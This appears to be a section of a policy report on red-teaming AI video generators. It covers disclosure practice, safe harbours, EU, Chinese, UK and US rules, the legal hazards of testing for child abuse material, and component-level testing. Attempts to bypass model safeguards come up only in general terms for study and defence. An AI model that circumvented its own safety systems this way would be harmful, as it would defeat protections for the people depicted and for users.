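NVIDIA and Microsoft released in full a set of tests that is not specific to video. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA launched the suite, Model Risk Bench, on 1 December 2026 and put it on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The suite combines evaluations with further training that targets the weaknesses they find, then measures how well the repair worked. Anyone can use it to look for failures, but it also helps developers fix the ones they find, so its open release is easier to defend than that of software that only attacks.

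### Reporting in stages, with permission to test

Researchers can publish in stages as an alternative to silence or full release. They first send each affected developer a private report with enough detail to reproduce the failure, and agree on a publication date. Ninety days is a common period in software security, about four times as long as OpenAI had in Mindgard's January case. The first public report then describes the kind of weakness, the success rates and the repairs that worked. Approved testers can get the code at this point, and everyone else can get it later if the repair withstands an attack by people who know how it works.

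A disclosure deadline needs an exception for evidence of active misuse, when users may need an immediate warning. It also needs to serve a different purpose for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair copies already in use. Companies that run the model on their own servers can still use the time to add filters, and the developer can delay a new version that has the same fault.

Vetted access lets a company give selected testers more than an ordinary account provides, such as a model without its production safeguards. These testers can find out which layer failed without first defeating the others. They usually depend on the company for access, so the agreement should state what they may publish and whether the company can delay publication.

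Independent testers without such an agreement risk losing their accounts or being sued. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI's policies prohibit attempts to bypass its safety systems, but a useful test of those systems involves such attempts. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow set rules. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre asked AI companies to extend that protection to safety testing and to add a technical safe harbour that would prevent good-faith testers from losing their accounts.

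A tester should check that a company's safe harbour covers attempts to produce prohibited content. A policy written for stolen data and software bugs may not, and a researcher who relied on it could lose access halfway through a study. The safe harbour should also specify how many requests a tester may make, what to do with harmful clips, and whether the tester may publish if the company never replies. Even a generous safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so it doesn't protect a tester who tries the same prompts on a competitor's service. It also doesn't make it legal to generate material that the law forbids.

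## What do law and standards require of developers and permit to testers?

Of the four jurisdictions compared here, only China requires most public video generators to pass a set safety test before launch. The European Union requires adversarial testing only for the largest models, although it is hard to comply with its new ban on sexual deepfakes without testing. Most British and American duties concern what happens to a clip after it is made. Testers who check whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if the model produces it.

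### When EU law makes a developer test

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The compute threshold is only an indicator, and the classification depends on whether the model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The developer of a model that only animates company logos could therefore argue that the model isn't general-purpose.

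A common approximation for the training compute of a transformer is

$$C\approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (small pieces of data) processed in training. Take an invented model with 10 billion parameters and 30,000 tokens per clip. It reaches $10^{23}$ FLOP after about 56 million clips, counting repeats. The approximation leaves out some of the work of relating distant parts of a clip, so the real model would get there sooner. Most serious commercial video models probably pass this mark.

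The Act requires adversarial testing only for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 55, their providers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. CADE Project gives the usual threshold as $10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute, though a model can also qualify on other criteria. The invented model would need 5.6 billion clips to reach the threshold. A large multimodal model that produces video alongside text is more likely to qualify than one that produces only video. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a model has reached the threshold.

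The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that an open-source licence may exempt a provider from the basic obligations, but not from those for systemic risk. The tests required under those obligations concern systemic risks, such as large-scale threats to safety or fundamental rights, so a developer could comply without ever testing whether its system can generate a humiliating clip of one pupil.

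The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documentation and test results. It can also evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access through an API or to the source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

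The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this supervision to some of the services around the models. The Commission's AI Office now generally supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. CapCut running ByteDance's Seedance would qualify if Seedance counts as general-purpose. Runway's service offering Kling would not, so national authorities would supervise it. The AI Office can request information, inspect premises and impose fines for the systems it supervises. It could therefore ask for the layer-by-layer test records that customers never see.

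Article 50(2) of the Act also requires providers of video generators of any size to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form, using a method that is effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Although this is a duty to label, providers have little basis for calling a mark robust unless they have tested it on compressed or trimmed clips.

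### What the EU's new ban asks of safeguards

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It prohibits putting a system on the market if such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second condition is the relevant one for ordinary video generators. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

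According to a recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. They have to account for foreseeable misuse, including bypasses that need no significant technical modification. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. The provider also has to correct misuse that it observes or others report.

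None of this formally requires providers to test, but it is hard to see how they could demonstrate anything without test results. The law sets no pass rate, and it is unclear whether a prompt that works once in 10,000 attempts counts as reproducible. A provider would be wise to record the failure rate, the number of attempts and the repairs, because a regulator may ask what the company knew and when. Providers are also compared with the state of the art, which will change as safeguards improve, so a test done at launch won't be enough for long.

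The legal definition is narrower than the sexual-content categories in the published benchmarks. It covers realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but excludes cartoons and unidentifiable people. The ban permits such material of adults if they consented. An assessor therefore needs separate labels for realism, identifiability, exposure and consent, and a benchmark's overall rate for "sexual content" can't show whether a system complies.

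It is difficult to say what counts as a significant modification of an open-weight model. If a user can disable an output checker by deleting one line of code, it would be odd to call that significant. Training the model further on thousands of clips probably is significant. Many cases fall in between, such as adding a small file that someone else trained. A developer would also take a considerable risk by relying on the argument that the ban applies only to AI systems and so doesn't cover a bare file of weights, because the recital expressly mentions open-source releases when it discusses corrective measures.

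### China's test before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They cover services that offer generated text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities if their service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A public video generator very likely meets that condition. Research and internal use fall outside the measures if the company offers nothing to the public.

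The national standard for the assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but regulators use it as a yardstick. It developed from a technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, which set these figures:

| Test set | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable outputs |
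| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The sample of 1,000 is large enough to distinguish services just above the limit from those just below it. A service with a true rate of 88% acceptable outputs would pass about 3% of the time, and one with 92% would pass about 99% of the time. But the overall rate can hide a complete failure on one risk. Some risks need only 20 of the 2,000 questions, so the sample would include about ten questions on each of those risks. If all ten questions on one risk led to unacceptable output, the overall score would fall by one percentage point.

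The limit on refusals is welcome, and none of the other three jurisdictions sets one for video generators. However, its test questions mainly cover subjects such as China's political system, culture and history, along with matters like gender and health. They are meant to stop a chatbot from avoiding these subjects altogether, so a service could meet the limit and still block a surgeon's training film. The 31 risks also include political offences such as inciting subversion of state power, so a pass partly reflects compliance with censorship.

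The measures plainly cover video, but the test figures are better suited to chatbots. For video, an assessor has to decide how many clips to generate per prompt, whether one bad frame makes a clip unacceptable, and whether a bland clip counts as a refusal. Two companies could decide these questions differently and both report 90%.

China's labelling rules are more specific about video. Since September 2025, services have had to put a visible label on the opening frame and near the player, and add a hidden label to the file's metadata. Separate rules on deep synthesis require services that edit faces or voices to prompt the user to obtain the person's consent, which is a weak safeguard if the user is willing to lie.

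### Duties in the UK and the US

UK law imposes no general duty to test video generators. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some leading models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August that the government would consider compulsory testing if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

Criminal law now gives developers a strong reason to test anyway. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make or supply a generator of "purported intimate images", with a maximum sentence of three years. The offence, in force since 29 June, covers programs, electronic information and services, so it can apply to both downloadable weights and hosted tools. It applies if a reasonable person would consider that the developer made or supplied the generator for that use, which should exclude most general video generators.

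A developer who is charged can defend themselves by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. The burden of proof is on the developer, so old test reports and records of repairs could matter a great deal in court. A report of a weakness that nobody repaired would presumably help the prosecution.

The same Act requires sharing platforms and search services to act on reports of non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. This duty would probably cover a generator with a public feed, as Sora had. Ofcom, the British regulator, finalised further rules on 16 November, which would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They require large platforms to detect child sexual abuse material in publicly shared content, including uncatalogued material, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). *Ofcom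 raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* (Society for Computers & Law) explains that the rules also extend hash matching, which compares uploads with fingerprints of known material. Detecting unknown material matters more for video generators because a newly generated clip has no stored fingerprint.

No general federal law in the US requires a developer to test a video generator before release. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither provision requires anyone to measure how easily a model can generate these images.

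Some state laws apply more directly to the generator. California's AI Transparency Act, which was due to apply from August 2026, requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to embed a hidden disclosure and offer a free detection tool. California also requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP to publish safety information, and the largest of them to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, defined as risks of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Tennessee's ELVIS Act can make a company liable for a tool whose main purpose is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission, which probably does not describe a general-purpose video model.

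| Jurisdiction | Test | Label | Prevent or remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Machine-readable marks | Ban on systems without adequate safeguards against two kinds of sexual material |
| China | Security assessment for influential public services | Visible labels and metadata | Providers must stop and remove illegal content |
| UK | No general duty | No general duty for generators | Intimate-image generator offence; 48-hour removal by platforms |
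| US | No general federal duty | California, for large providers | 48-hour removal by platforms |

### Testing for material that is illegal to make

Most security tests harm nobody and break no law, but testing a system for child sexual abuse material can produce illegal output. In the UK, making or possessing a realistic computer-generated indecent image of a child is an offence. US federal law covers generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child, and some obscene images that are not realistic. Lawyers have argued in court over how far the US Constitution protects private possession of wholly artificial images, and this uncertainty probably deters testers.

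Automation makes the problem worse, because an unattended red-teaming run could create and save hundreds of illegal files overnight. US law has a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them, but it would be of little use to a tester whose software was designed to collect failures.

Developers also have no lawful way to find out how well their safeguards work. The UK government acknowledged in a memorandum on the bill that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail". Its solution is a defence for government-authorised testers. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explained that the scheme would also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. As the responsible minister, he then presented the defence to the House of Lords on 27 November 2025 (Parallel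 Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

Since 29 June 2026, the Home Secretary or another Secretary of State has been able to make regulations that set up the defence. A tester has the defence only after Parliament has approved the regulations and the tester has been individually authorised. The regulations can impose conditions and fees, and make it an offence to break the conditions.

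The scheme also has a gap that matters for video. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists the offences for which regulations can provide a defence, and the list includes creating a purported intimate image but not the new offence of making or supplying a generator of such images. A tester who trains an open-weight model further to see whether its safeguards survive might have "adapted" a generator, and would then have to rely on the separate defence of having taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. Ministers can add offences to the list, and this seems an obvious one to add.

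Another new offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, covers making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. It was not yet in force in late August 2026. In May, the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirmed that models optimised for this purpose were still legal to possess. The Act will also extend the law on "paedophile manuals" to guidance on creating such images. A file of successful attack prompts might count as guidance, so a tester could need authorisation for the prompts as well as the clips.

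The EU has left its member states to decide whether such testing is lawful. According to a recital of its new regulation, the ban shouldn't prevent legitimate red-teaming where national law offers a "without right" defence. This doesn't make the testing lawful in a country without such a defence. Intimate imagery of adults is easier to test because volunteers can give explicit consent to the generation. Even so, the harmless-scene test described earlier is better for the volunteers and usually enough to check whether a service enforces consent.

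US proposals have so far dealt mainly with training data. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in 2025, would have NIST write voluntary guidance on finding and removing abuse material in datasets. Developers who followed it would get some protection from liability. This protection would help companies clean their data, but would not obviously cover someone who generates new material to test a model. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, has argued for a safe harbour that covers red-teaming.

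### What testers do instead

The usual substitute is to test the component concepts separately. An assessor checks whether the model can produce adult nudity and whether it can depict children in ordinary scenes. If it can do both, the developer should assume it can combine them. If it can't produce nudity at all, the risk is much lower, at least until someone trains it further. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, and the non-profit All Tech Is Human also recommend keeping images of children separate from adult sexual content during training.

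Testers can also assess output checkers one component at a time. The first Sora's classifier flagged 97.9% of realistic images of children, a rate OpenAI could measure lawfully. A service might pair such a classifier with a nudity detector that catches 98% of lawful adult test clips, and block a clip only when both flag it. The pair would catch about 96% of illegal clips if their errors were unrelated and both worked as well on illegal clips as on the test material. Neither assumption is safe, because an age classifier may rely partly on clothes, toys or a classroom, which illegal clips may not show.

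A developer can test the prompt filter without rendering anything, although the prompts also need legal review. To test a classifier on real material, the developer can ask a body with legal authority to run it and return only the counts. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts work under an agreement between British police and prosecutors, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children handles reports in the US. Both organisations supply hashes for checking training data, but they have other work and can't run tests for every start-up.

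Any of these tests can still produce an illegal clip by accident. The software should stop when a detector flags a clip as possibly illegal, and the developer should agree with a lawyer in advance on who may look at the file, whom to notify and when to delete it. Staff shouldn't forward it to colleagues for a second opinion, since that could count as distribution.

### Accounts, contracts and computer misuse

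For other content, a tester with a normal account is more likely to break a contract than a criminal law. Without a safe harbour, the tester can still lose the account or be sued.

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they only misuse information they may access. This makes it hard to argue that typing a prohibited prompt into one's own account is hacking, although the Court didn't settle every question about contractual limits. Using stolen credentials, as in Microsoft's case, is a much clearer violation.

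Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers work on security flaws, and a prosecutor might not count a system's ability to generate degrading videos as one. It also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research into bias and harmful output in generative AI. It reasoned that the main obstacles, such as account suspensions, came from the platforms rather than from copyright law's rules on breaking digital locks. That is probably correct, but the decision gave researchers no new protection.

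The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has long lacked a general defence for good-faith research, and ministers have discussed adding one. The authorised-testing scheme doesn't provide such a defence, because its list of offences includes none from the 1990 Act. A tester needs the company's written permission before probing accounts, servers or another customer's data.

Testers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware avoid the problem of access to somebody else's computer, but the licence can still restrict them. A tester in London, for instance, might need MiniMax's permission to assess H3, because the licence excludes the UK. The criminal law on the output applies whether the model runs on the tester's hardware or somebody else's.

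### What the guidance says about video

A developer looking for a test procedure will find plenty of guidance on AI and very little on video.

| Guidance | What it offers | What it says about video |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | Risks and suggested actions, including red-teaming | Includes deepfakes and abusive imagery; no test procedure for clips |
| NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* | Survey of watermarks, provenance, detection and safeguards against sexual abuse imagery | Covers video watermarks and detection directly |
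| OWASP's testing and red-teaming guides | Procedures for models and the applications around them | Mostly general advice on multimodal inputs |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of attack techniques and real cases | Deepfakes appear mainly as an attacker's tool |

NIST's 2024 report on synthetic content is the most useful of the four for video. It covers filtering training data, prompts and outputs, and discusses red-teaming against sexual abuse imagery. It also explains why watermarks need testing after ordinary changes to a file. But it is a survey of methods, so it doesn't specify how many clips to generate or what failure rate to accept.

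OWASP is more helpful for the service around the model, such as the prompt rewriter, the upload system and the permissions for registered faces. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, designed ATLAS to give security teams a common vocabulary for describing attacks. An assessor could use it to record a poisoned training set or a stolen model. The deepfake cases in ATLAS largely concern people who use fake video to get past identity checks. In those cases the generator worked as its user intended, and the failure was in someone else's identity check.

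None of these documents specifies how to handle frame order, how many render seeds to use or how to judge sound and picture together. Following one of them shows that a developer considered the right kinds of risk, but it is weak evidence that the developer tested the video generator well. A buyer or regulator who sees "tested in line with NIST guidance" should ask for the number of clips per category, the seeds and the judge's error rates.
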